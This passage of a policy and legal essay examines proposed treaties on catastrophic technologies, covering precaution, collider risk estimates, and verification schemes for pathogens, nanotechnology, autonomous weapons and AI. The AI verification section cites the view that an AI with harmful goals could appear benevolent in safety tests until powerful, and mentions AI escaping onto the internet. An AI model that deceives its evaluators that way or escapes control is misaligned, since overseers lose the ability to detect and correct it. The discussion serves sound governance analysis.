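Seth Baum, the director of GCRI, raised a similar difficulty when he interviewed Wilson for *Meet The Team Tuesdays*. His main criticism of the paper was that it did not address countries' "great incentive to ignore the treaties". Wilson agreed that the problem was very difficult. He had represented small island states at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, and he compared the stalled talks to watching the islands drown in slow motion. He thought a treaty would probably need massive public pressure, which he considered inevitable as people began to debate the ethics of the technologies,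 perhaps with a catastrophe looming. If governments waited until then, though, the treaty might come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

The evidence from other treaties is discouraging for Wilson's proposal. Approval of the Stockholm Convention stalled in the US Senate over the power to add new chemicals to it. In 2001 the United States also withdrew from talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of the cost to its biotechnology industry. Wilson wanted a power to add whole technologies, and the countries with the most to lose would have been the ones whose membership mattered most. He wrote in his popular summary that most countries had resisted action, "particularly industry-leaders like the United States".

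Some critics would oppose governments handing over such powers even if they were willing. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that national governments have clearer political accountability than global institutions, and that separate and even competing centres of control have advantages. He also fears that a global sovereign with modern technology could itself threaten humanity's future.

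The last of these fears does not fit Wilson's proposal well, because his experts would have had no army and governments could have overruled them. The point about accountability is stronger, because a citizen who objected to a ban would have had no vote on the experts, and under the two-thirds rule even a majority of governments might have been unable to help. Competition between countries is useful when they are trying out different defences, such as vaccines, because one success can protect everyone. But competition to develop something that could escape is dangerous, since a single failure can harm everyone. Wilson's treaty was aimed mainly at this second situation, where Lerner's preference for separate control is least convincing.

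Governments might have delegated a much smaller power to experts, such as setting minimum laboratory standards for a short list of pathogens, with extra voting weight for the countries that did most of the research. Those countries already had high-security laboratories and would have gained from better safety elsewhere. The AI failsafe looks equally modest, but it would have been harder to accept because foreign experts would have needed to examine the software that controlled a country's weapons before approving the mechanism. A military power would have been very unlikely to allow that.

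## How could a treaty set duties when no hazard had been shown?

A framework convention deals with uncertainty by postponing the hard obligations until scientists know more. Wilson wanted obligations from the start, so his treaty needed a rule for deciding when an unproven danger was serious enough to justify restrictions. He took the rule from the precautionary principle. By one count he cites, the principle has at least twenty versions, which differ mainly in whether governments may, should or must act before the science is settled.

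### What treaties mean by precaution

The mildest version of the precautionary principle only removes scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Under Article 3(3) of the 1992 climate convention, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against serious or irreversible damage. Small island states had argued for precaution in the negotiations because waiting was too dangerous for them. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador told delegates in 1991, in a speech quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). Wilson objects that a government could comply while doing nothing if it gave another reason, such as cost. The word "should" also makes the provision a recommendation.

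He leaves out the opening of the same article, under which the parties "should take precautionary measures" against climate change. Article 3(3) therefore recommends action as well as ruling out an excuse for delay. But his main complaint holds, because neither sentence obliges the parties to act.

Other treaties use precaution as an exception to a different duty. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires a country to have scientific evidence for restricting imports on health grounds. Article 5.7 lets a country impose a provisional restriction when the evidence is insufficient, but the country must then seek better evidence and review the restriction. Because each country decides whether to use this exception, levels of protection vary. Wilson thought this unsuitable for a catastrophe that could start in one country and reach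 all the others. However, he thought a similar exception would be useful in his proposed treaty, to stop trade law from blocking its restrictions.

He wanted a positive duty to act, modeled on CITES, the endangered-species convention. Under the provision he quotes, governments that are uncertain about a species "shall" act in the best interest of its conservation. Specific rules put this into practice. For example, before governments can remove a species from the list of those threatened with extinction, they must move it to a less strict list and monitor the effects of trade.

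The example is weaker than Wilson thought. The wording he attributes to the 1973 convention comes from a resolution that the parties adopted in 1994, which is soft law and applies only to how governments decide which species to list. The binding part is the convention's trade controls, which take effect once a species is listed. Still, this is a workable way to give a vague principle some force, and Wilson's treaty would have worked similarly, with a finding by the experts in place of the listing.

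### From concern to restriction

Wilson accepted that governments would probably not impose widespread rules for entirely speculative risks, so his procedure starts with the available data on a technology. Experts would assess whether the data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk exceeded an acceptable level. If so, every member state would have to apply the required measures, which could range from controls to a ban while research continued. The developer would have to rebut the finding to carry on.

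His example is a swarm of nanorobots that would search for oil underground, an idea already being researched. If the experts found the risks uncertain but worrying, all member states would have to regulate or prohibit the swarms. A company could not avoid these rules by moving its work to another member state. It would have to produce evidence that the concern was unfounded.

The phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" comes from a 2000 European Commission policy paper. It has no numerical threshold, and Wilson did not supply one. He expected public opinion to guide the experts, but someone would still have had to turn that opinion into a threshold.

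The trigger would have worked best for bioengineering, because the bird flu experiments had produced measurements in ferrets and laboratories had a record of escapes. Superintelligent AI was harder, because in 2013 the case against it consisted of arguments about what such a machine might do. The experts could not have acted on AI if they had insisted on observations, but accepting a plausible argument from a qualified scientist might also have forced them to restrict the Large Hadron Collider.

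Making the developer answer the concern is a strong form of precaution, and there is a good practical reason for it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 1995 dissent by Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, in a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it, which is plainly true of a company developing AI. However, the court held in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach did not in itself reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. Wilson's treaty would therefore have had to reverse the burden expressly. His version was fairly moderate, since the experts had to show grounds for concern before the developer had to prove anything.

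### Guarding against the worst case

For some risks, no amount of research will produce a probability. Wilson's fallback for these risks, and the basis of his AI failsafe, was a rule from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It would require states to guard against an "extremely bad worst case scenario", however unlikely, but only if the cost was modest and did not take money from other crucial needs.

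The idea resembles maximin, a rule from decision theory that favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed strictly, maximin would justify giving up almost any benefit to avoid a remote disaster. Limiting the burden a precaution can impose prevents that, but it also restricts the rule to light precautions. The rule might require an off switch, but it would not require stopping the development of superintelligence, even if that were the only reliable way to prevent the worst case.

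Wilson also suggested a stricter rule, restricting a technology until evidence showed that any harm could be kept below the level of a global catastrophe. His rule against making certain viruses before a vaccine existed took this approach. The stricter rule has no cost limit, and he did not explain how the experts should choose between it and the milder one. For AI, that choice could determine whether developers had to add a safety device or stop work.

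### What the collider estimates measure

Wilson used the Large Hadron Collider to show how much estimates of a catastrophic risk can differ. He attributed a figure of 1 in 50 million to the astronomer Martin Rees, and a range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. One way to compare these is by expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. The table assumes a world population of 6.5 billion.

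| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 million | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |

Expected deaths are a way of weighing a small chance of a huge loss against more ordinary risks. The figure of 130 was not a predicted death toll, since the collider would kill either everyone or no one. The highest figure is 5,000 times the lowest, a difference that could easily have changed a regulator's decision. If the treaty's experts had set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, they would have permitted the collider on Rees's figure and stopped it on any figure in Ord's range.

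But the estimates measure different things. The figure of 1 in 50 million matches one that physicists had calculated for an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). That calculation covered only strangelets, not black holes. The physicists reasoned that if the machine's collisions could make dangerous strangelets, natural collisions in space would make them too, and astronomers would see more exploding stars. They used the observed number of explosions to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

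Kent (2002) stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the result is an upper limit for ten years of operation. The true risk could be zero, so the limit does not contradict CERN's conclusion that there was no danger, although Wilson claims that the estimates he quotes "obviously contradict" it. Ord also treated 1 in 50 million as the strangelet figure in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post written before the launch, and warned that it held only if the underlying physics was correct.

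Ord's range does contradict CERN, but Wilson gives the wrong source for it. He cites a 2010 paper that first appeared as a preprint by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable* (2008). The preprint does not estimate the chance of a disaster, and it mentions 1 in 10,000 only as an illustrative chance that the collider's safety argument contained a serious error. Wilson's range appears in a correction at the foot of Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008), where the journalist Ronald Bailey reports it as Ord's overall estimate, so it is Ord's personal judgement.

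Ord and colleagues were making a more general point. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. To find the overall probability, one must also allow for a mistake:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster when it is flawed, the second term of the sum is one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

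A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The RHIC safety case had a gap that went unnoticed for the first five years of operation. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

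The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, this number would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They objected that nobody had given good reasons for thinking it was that low, though they did not claim it was higher. They wanted further study by a group that included people other than physicists.

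The rebuttal stage of Wilson's procedure is harder than it looks. Kent calculated that existing policy on radiation hazards would imply a limit of about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year for a risk to everyone alive, even without counting future generations. A single safety argument could hardly meet that limit, because the chance of an error in it would be far larger. Developers could do better with several independent arguments. CERN's case on black holes, for instance, was that they should evaporate, that any that didn't should keep an electric charge, and that if both of these were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the ways the others could fail. A treaty that required several independent arguments would be more practical than one that required proof of a tiny probability.

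Wilson's cheap-precautions rule would have been sensible here. It would have required the modest step of paying outsiders to check CERN's work, but not abandoning a machine that had cost at least $8 billion.

### Can precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein was also a leading critic of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he complained that it threatened to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each can carry a risk. In the dispute over the bird flu experiments, for example, one side feared that a virus would escape from the laboratory, and the other feared a natural outbreak with no remedy ready. The worst case is a pandemic either way, so a rule based only on the worst case cannot settle the dispute.

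Some people made the same objection about the collider. *Why the world won't end, part 8*, on the website America's Future, raised the possibility that cancelling the experiments would leave people ignorant of physics they would need to prevent a later calamity. Ord and colleagues answered worries this vague with the example of dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but with no known way for that to happen, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A regulator can therefore ignore dangers that have no plausible mechanism.

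That reply does not settle the bird flu case, where both dangers have a plausible mechanism and the experts would have to compare them. Wilson's procedure did not require the experts to consider the dangers of a restriction. He and Baum considered those dangers elsewhere, when they proposed judging bioengineering research by its net effect on catastrophic risk, and that test would have improved the treaty.

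A related objection is that people die while a beneficial technology is delayed. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement that it threatens human existence. If a new technology would save 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year ban would lead to a million deaths, more than the expected deaths at the top of Ord's range. Someone who counts the future generations lost through extinction would reach a different answer, but governments do not generally count them when making policy.

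Druzin and colleagues reply that the main statements of the precautionary principle call for "cost-effective" measures, which doesn't require the benefits to exceed the costs. They add that Sunstein accepted a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Both points are correct, but neither fully answers McGinnis's objection. Cost-effectiveness means reaching a goal as cheaply as possible, and it doesn't help decide how much medical progress to give up for that goal. Wilson's fallback included a limit on cost, but his main procedure did not, so "reasonable grounds for concern" could have led to an expensive ban without anyone having to consider its cost.

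### Who decides what is reasonable?

The phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" does not settle a scientific dispute, because experts still have to decide whose concern is reasonable. This went badly in the RHIC case, where a group of physicists calculated several upper limits on the risk, the weakest of which was 1 in 5,000. The first version of their paper said that even this limit left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it, and made no further judgement about what limit was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had already authorised the experiments on the basis of the original version.

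These capable physicists considered their theoretical arguments sufficient without the limits. They erred in judging how much risk the public should accept, which was outside their expertise. Kent wanted experts with no stake in a particular experiment to debate limits on acceptable risk, and wanted those limits agreed before anyone proposed the experiment. Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis prompted partly by the collider, similarly recommends examining who made an assessment and whether they relied on flawed or incomplete knowledge.

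Wilson proposed including civil society among the experts, along with courts that would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones. This duty would make it harder for a profession to ignore unwelcome warnings. It could also force courts to consider invented disasters, a concern of the German Constitutional Court, which had asked for a coherent account of how the harm would occur. Wilson could have required such an account without demanding proof.

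It would have been better for governments to write the acceptable level of risk into the treaty and leave experts to judge whether a technology exceeded it. The experts would still disagree, as they do about AI, but a government deciding whether to join would know how cautious the regulator was supposed to be.

### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

Wilson assumed that governments would have to create a precautionary duty by treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in the Michigan Journal of International Law that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of AI causing human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

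Proponents argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, that it applies outside environmental protection, and that it can require states to act rather than only permit them to. Their best authority is a 2011 opinion on seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It connected precaution with the duty of due diligence and held that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal applied a similar approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea.

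The premise that precaution already covers AI is doubtful, because both opinions concern the environment and the article's own footnotes cite considerable contrary authority. The WTO's appeal judges wrote in 1998 that the precautionary principle had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" and thinks precaution can require action, concluded in 2007 that its reach in general international law was limited to the environment.

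The other part of the argument rests on the right to life, which states must protect as well as respect. This duty is useful for regulating AI because it covers dangers from private companies, although human rights law does not bind the companies themselves. It also covers threats that no human controls, such as natural disasters, and can extend to harm that a state's activities cause abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has interpreted the duty as requiring states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, whether or not anyone dies.

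A disputed danger may not count as reasonably foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered what rising seas might do in 10 to 15 years. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The article also relies on European cases about dangerous activities, including one about a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where an expert report had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. Nobody disputed that methane could explode. These cases show that a state must act before a known hazard causes harm, but not that it must act while experts disagree about whether the hazard exists.

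If evidence made loss of control over AI reasonably foreseeable, the ordinary duty to protect life would apply without any change in the law, and the status of the precautionary principle would matter much less. Druzin and colleagues rely chiefly on warnings from AI researchers, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. These warnings are a reasonable basis for a duty to investigate, but a weaker one for a duty to stop or license particular research, because the survey does not show which systems are dangerous.

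Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not replace a treaty. A state would have to assess the risk and set up licensing and supervision, but it could choose the means, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. Two governments could therefore meet the same duty with very different rules, which is the outcome Wilson wanted to prevent. Also, China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is customary law and binds every state, but they would still have to show that the custom includes a duty to act on uncertain risks.

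They also suggest that developers should not be allowed to market AI until its possible harmful effects, including any threat to human existence, are "fully understood". They acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. This requirement would be much stricter than Wilson's procedure, in which the experts first had to find grounds for concern and the developer could answer them. Nobody fully understands the possible effects of a general-purpose technology before people use it, so a government that applied the test literally would have to keep almost every new AI system off the market.

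## How would violations have been detected and punished?

A government that restricts its own laboratories needs a way to know whether other governments are restricting theirs. Otherwise it may fear that it has given up a useful technology while its rivals continue in secret. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Enforcement is the response to a violation, which can range from fines to referral to the UN Security Council.

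Howard and Wilson both included provisions for detecting and punishing violations. Two other proposals set out more detailed systems, each for a single field. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) covers research on dangerous organisms, and *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) covers weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The table compares these proposals with the two weapons conventions that most of the writers had in mind.

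| Agreement or proposal | What states must declare | Who may inspect | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, under the treaty itself | Nobody, unless the Security Council investigates | Security Council | Whatever the Council decides |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, and plants handling listed chemicals | International inspectors, routinely or on challenge | Member governments | Loss of treaty rights, joint measures, referral to the UN |
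| Howard, Version A | Nature, place and results of nanotechnology work, as far as practicable | Other member states, after giving notice | Nobody named | Compensation for damage |
| Howard, Version B | Any known or suspected nanotechnology | A new prohibition organisation | The same organisation | Compensation, referral to the Security Council |
| Steinbruner and colleagues | Researchers, laboratories and planned projects | Local, national and international overseers | Review bodies, with appeal to national courts | Prosecution; for states, sanctions or force |
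| Wilson | Dangerous facilities, planned work, certain equipment | International authorities | Expert body and science courts, or an international court | Fines, injunctions, state liability |
| Gubrud and Altmann | Remotely operated weapons | A treaty organisation | The same organisation, through an inquiry | Penalties under national law |

### The inspected treaty and the uninspected one

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party declares its chemical weapons and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals in large amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites to check the declarations. A party that suspects cheating anywhere else can demand an inspection there, called a challenge inspection. The OPCW's executive council of 41 governments can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

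By 2013 no government had asked for a challenge inspection. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The power to request one may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody had shown that it did.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Hughes (2007) notes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed inspectors to visit laboratories. The United States rejected it in 2001, and the talks collapsed. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity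 College in Connecticut, attributes the decision to worries about biotechnology companies' trade secrets and the secrecy of American biodefence research. The talks were already in difficulty because developing countries wanted help in acquiring biotechnology in return. (He also writes that the United States left the convention itself, which is wrong. It gave up only the negotiations.)

The difference had a technical reason as well as a political one. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs tonnes, and making it uses up known ingredients in known proportions, so an inspector can check whether the quantities add up. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so there is no meaningful quantity to check. Missiles are easier to check than either. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen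 years and watched every truck leaving it, according to AMC Insights (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The method worked because a missile could not leave the factory without a large vehicle.

### Howard's visitors

Version A of Howard's treaty opens all nanotechnology facilities, including company and university laboratories, to representatives of other member states, even rival ones, "on a basis of reciprocity" and after reasonable advance notice. The wording comes from the Outer Space Treaty, where it applies to stations on the Moon. Governments gave up very little by agreeing to it in 1967, because nobody had a Moon station. Howard asked how inspection of nanotechnology facilities could coexist with commercial secrecy, but did not offer an answer.

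Reciprocity would also have weakened the inspections. A state with no laboratories of its own would have had nothing to offer in return for access, although an accident could have harmed its people as much as anyone's. Advance notice matters more in a laboratory than on the Moon, because a sample is easier to hide quickly than a building. If the visitors found something dangerous, their government would have had to inform the other parties or the UN Secretary-General, and in some cases it could have requested consultations. Version A gave nobody the power to decide whether a state had broken the treaty. A state would have owed compensation for damage its machines did abroad, but the draft set no penalty for building a forbidden weapon that had not yet hurt anyone.

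Version B has much stronger verification and enforcement provisions. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide verification system, and states would have to report any nanotechnology they discovered or suspected. Inspectors could conduct challenge inspections of former nanotechnology laboratories and unmonitored sites. If a state failed to enforce the ban, the organisation would consider whether the failure was deliberate and could refer the case to the Security Council.

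A total ban also makes an inspector's job simpler. Any atomic engineering would violate Version B, whatever its purpose, whereas an inspector who found a dangerous virus under the Biological Weapons Convention would have to decide whether the scientists had a peaceful purpose. However, Version B would also have banned useful work in electronics and medicine.

But Howard left the details of verification to an annex he did not write, and disputes over such details can prevent a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. That summer they settled for a treaty that permitted underground tests, which were the hardest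 to detect from abroad. Howard's annex would have had to set the number of inspections for thousands of laboratories.

His draft also lets a state complain to the organisation about an unnecessary or malicious inspection request. It does not specify whether the inspection goes ahead in the meantime. If the inspection has to wait, a guilty government could use the complaint to gain time to clear the site.

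### Wilson's register and his courts

Wilson would have required laboratories above a certain level of danger to register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. He modeled this on a 2002 US law that applies similar rules to companies supplying food to American consumers. A food company has a reason to register because US officials can hold its products at the border if it doesn't. A secret weapons laboratory has nothing to sell, so it would have no such reason. Wilson proposed regular inspections of the laboratories, but not challenge inspections of places that had failed to register.

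Wilson's tagging scheme for DNA synthesisers, the machines that build custom DNA, could have caught some unregistered laboratories. The biologist George Church had proposed that governments license the machines, fit them with electronic locators and program them to refuse dangerous sequences. Under Wilson's plan, experts would have updated the list of forbidden sequences once or twice a year. Controlling the machines is better than relying on declarations, because unregistered laboratories would need them too. The scheme would still have missed machines sold before the rule, and a skilled user might have ordered a forbidden sequence in harmless-looking pieces and joined them afterwards.

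Wilson also wanted to limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what regulators could effectively oversee. A cap would have made inspection cheaper and reduced the number of places where an accident could happen. Governments would also have had to decide which countries could have the laboratories, and he proposed no way of allocating them.

Laboratories that broke the safety rules would pay substantial fines, and governments would be liable for significant damage caused by their failure to regulate. Fines suit careless companies with money to lose. State liability could make a government take more care to prevent an accident that might kill a few hundred people, but it would deter less as the potential disaster grew, because no government could pay for a global catastrophe and nobody would survive an extinction to claim compensation.

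Wilson proposed two ways to judge disputes. Each state could set up a "science court" staffed by lawyers who understood the technology, or the treaty could create an international court to which private citizens could bring cases. For some activities, a developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable to win. The international court could also take over enforcement from the expert body, imposing penalties and ordering people to stop dangerous work.

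The international court was a better choice than a national science court, which would often have had to rule against its own government or a valued domestic industry. A state that wanted to cheat could also have appointed compliant judges to a national court. Letting citizens sue was useful because governments are often reluctant to accuse one another. But citizens can sue only over projects they know about, so the court would have depended on the same inspections and registers as everyone else.

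### Licensing people instead of counting materials

John Steinbruner and his colleagues at the University of Maryland thought the main danger was well-meaning scientists beginning work whose consequences they had not foreseen, rather than deliberate cheating. They argued that terrorists could not do the basic science themselves and would have to take it from legitimate researchers, so a system that made ordinary research safer would help against both dangers.

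The proposed system consisted mainly of licensing and independent review. Governments would license everyone who did the relevant research, including students and technicians, after checking their qualifications, background and training in the possible misuse of their work. Laboratories would need licences too, and officials would vet cleaners and secretaries. Before any project began, independent reviewers would weigh its risks and benefits. A local committee would review work that might make a harmless organism dangerous, and national authorities would review work with known threats such as anthrax. A new international authority would approve and monitor the few projects that could endanger a large part of humanity, such as research on smallpox.

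The overseers would compare each laboratory's reports with those of its partners, its published papers and its patent applications, and could also visit the laboratory. The riskiest projects could take place only at designated sites, under continuous video monitoring and with rules against anyone working alone, as with nuclear weapons. Steinbruner and colleagues compared this oversight to financial accounting, where routine disclosure makes fraud harder to hide, though some people still commit it. They expected such disclosure to protect people better than hostile inspections called only after an accusation.

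Under this design, the scientists who ran the 2011 bird flu experiments would have needed approval before altering the virus, not just advice about publication afterwards. It is unclear whether that approval would have been national or international. The detailed list put making a known threat more transmissible in the national category, but the general description reserved for the international authority any work that might create a significantly more dangerous pathogen. Reviewers might also have approved the experiments. One of their questions was whether the same organism was likely to arise naturally anyway, and the experiments' defenders argued that it was.

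Deliberate evasion was harder to deal with. In the prototype database, the international authority could not read a local committee's files without permission. This protected trade secrets, but it meant the authority had to rely on the committee to refer dangerous projects to it. A government could also exempt its own military laboratories. Steinbruner and colleagues argued that defiance would be more conspicuous once nearly every country took part, and that the Security Council might then order inspections, sanctions or, in extreme cases, military action.

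That reply assumes that the most powerful countries would comply. For the most dangerous projects, the duty to disclose would have overridden commercial secrecy and national security. The United States had refused a less demanding protocol six years earlier and was building a large new biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Cost was a smaller obstacle. By the proposal's estimate, research oversight might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the US National Institutes of Health had requested $1.9 billion for bioterrorism research in 2007 alone.

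They thought preventing abuse by the overseers might be harder in the long run than getting scientists to comply. An authority that could read unpublished research could leak it or block a rival's work, so they wanted penalties for unauthorised disclosure. They also expected that American scientists would have a constitutional right to appeal in court if the authority rejected their projects.

### The first ideas for checking software

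Hughes was one of the few early writers to consider how inspectors would check AI. He thought even "anytime, anywhere" inspections were losing their value in biology and nanotechnology, because dangerous work could fit into ever smaller laboratories. For AI research, he wrote, the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant", so surveillance would have to cover the world's computer networks. He suggested that the public and private groups already fighting computer viruses could work with police and military cyber units to watch for software that had begun to act with its own will.

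Antivirus companies can find a virus because it spreads to their customers' machines, where they can collect copies and learn to recognise it. The comparison with AI is limited because an AI under development on a private computer need not spread. Hughes's network might have detected an AI that escaped onto the internet, but only after the project he wanted to prevent had succeeded.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann, who had earlier proposed size limits on small robots, wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts campaigning against autonomous weapons. They pointed out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because most such vehicles have no room for people. A ban that still allowed remote control would be much harder to check, because the same drone could be legal or illegal depending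 on its software, and the change might be as simple as flipping a switch.

They concluded that proving the absence of such an option in software was "virtually impossible", and that no army would tolerate the search. They therefore proposed to check each attack afterwards:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves the sensor images, the commands, a video of the operator's hands and the identity codes of the operator and commander.
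2. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, calculates a short code from that record, known as a hash, and stores it with the time. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash.
3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the code from the console.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the codes, while the army keeps the records themselves.
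5. If someone alleges that a machine attacked on its own, the army produces the record. Inspectors check that it matches the code and that the human order came before the shot.

The scheme lets an army prove something about an attack without revealing its tactics or software, because an enemy could learn nothing useful from the codes alone. But it cannot show that the operator exercised any real judgement, and Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. An army could also build weapons without glass boxes and keep them for a war. In a shorter post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argued that routine inspections and national intelligence services should reveal any secret programme large enough to matter strategically, since such weapons would need extensive testing.

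Little of this carries over to general AI. An attack happens at a known time, so inspectors can ask for the record of it. With general AI, the fear was that a program would improve itself, possibly without anyone outside the building noticing. If the program then caused a catastrophe, even a perfect record of how it started would be of little use.

### What could an inspector have seen in 2013?

Suppose that in 2013 a treaty had banned unlicensed work on general AI, with the same inspection powers as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that one government suspected a company in another country of violating it. The company might have resembled DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 to build general AI. In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers published a paper on a program that had learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen.

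The first difficulty would have been detecting prohibited AI research. Such research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, as Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out in an extended abstract on AI arms races, while making a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium and large specialised equipment. Satellite photographs of a company breaking the rules would have shown an ordinary office building, and the company would have bought the same computers as thousands of other firms.

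Inspectors would also have arrived too late to catch a software project. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can take up to 108 hours after that to let it inside the site, though the team can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. Traces of a nerve agent may survive several days of cleaning, and a reactor is too large to drive away unnoticed. But a programmer could have copied the whole project to another country over the internet within the notice period, and wiped the machines before the inspectors entered.

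Inspectors who gained access to a site could have counted its computers and checked its electricity use, but this would have revealed little about whether the site was violating a treaty. In 2012 a system built by Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. He had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The same year Google used about 1,000 machines to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and in 2013 researchers at Stanford University trained one of similar size on three machines. A treaty limit based on the number of machines Google used would have been out of date within a year. A large cluster might also have been used for something unrelated, such as weather forecasting.

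Reading the code of a program that learns from examples would not have shown inspectors whether its developers hoped to win at video games or to match human intelligence, because such code may be quite short and the same method can serve many purposes. Much of what the program could do would be stored in millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody could read its abilities from those. Running the program would show what it could do at the time, but not what it might do after further training or after rewriting itself. Shulman and Armstrong added that a system with harmful goals could appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, and cause harm only once it had more power.

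People would have been the best source of evidence. Few researchers openly worked towards general AI in 2013, and many of them gave talks and published papers. An inspector could have interviewed the staff, read their e-mails and asked why several experts had suddenly stopped publishing. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations, and a similar rule for AI might have produced an informer. Licensing on the model of Steinbruner and colleagues would have covered the known researchers. But it would have been harder to enforce on programmers, who could leave a licensed company and carry on at home, than on biologists, who need supplies and a secure laboratory to work with dangerous viruses.

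At the end of the visit, the inspectors might have reported that the company hoped to build general AI but had not come close. They could not have certified that no copy existed elsewhere or that the work had stopped. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that governments would need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member country to be sure of this. Baum and Wilson feared that similar surveillance could itself lead to a catastrophe.

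All this assumes that a small team with ordinary computers could have built a dangerous system. If general AI turned out to need enormous computing power, inspectors would again have had something large to look for. Nobody knew in 2013 whether it would, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) later treated advanced AI's reliance on thousands of specialised chips as a reason to think inspection feasible.

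### Would punishment have come in time?

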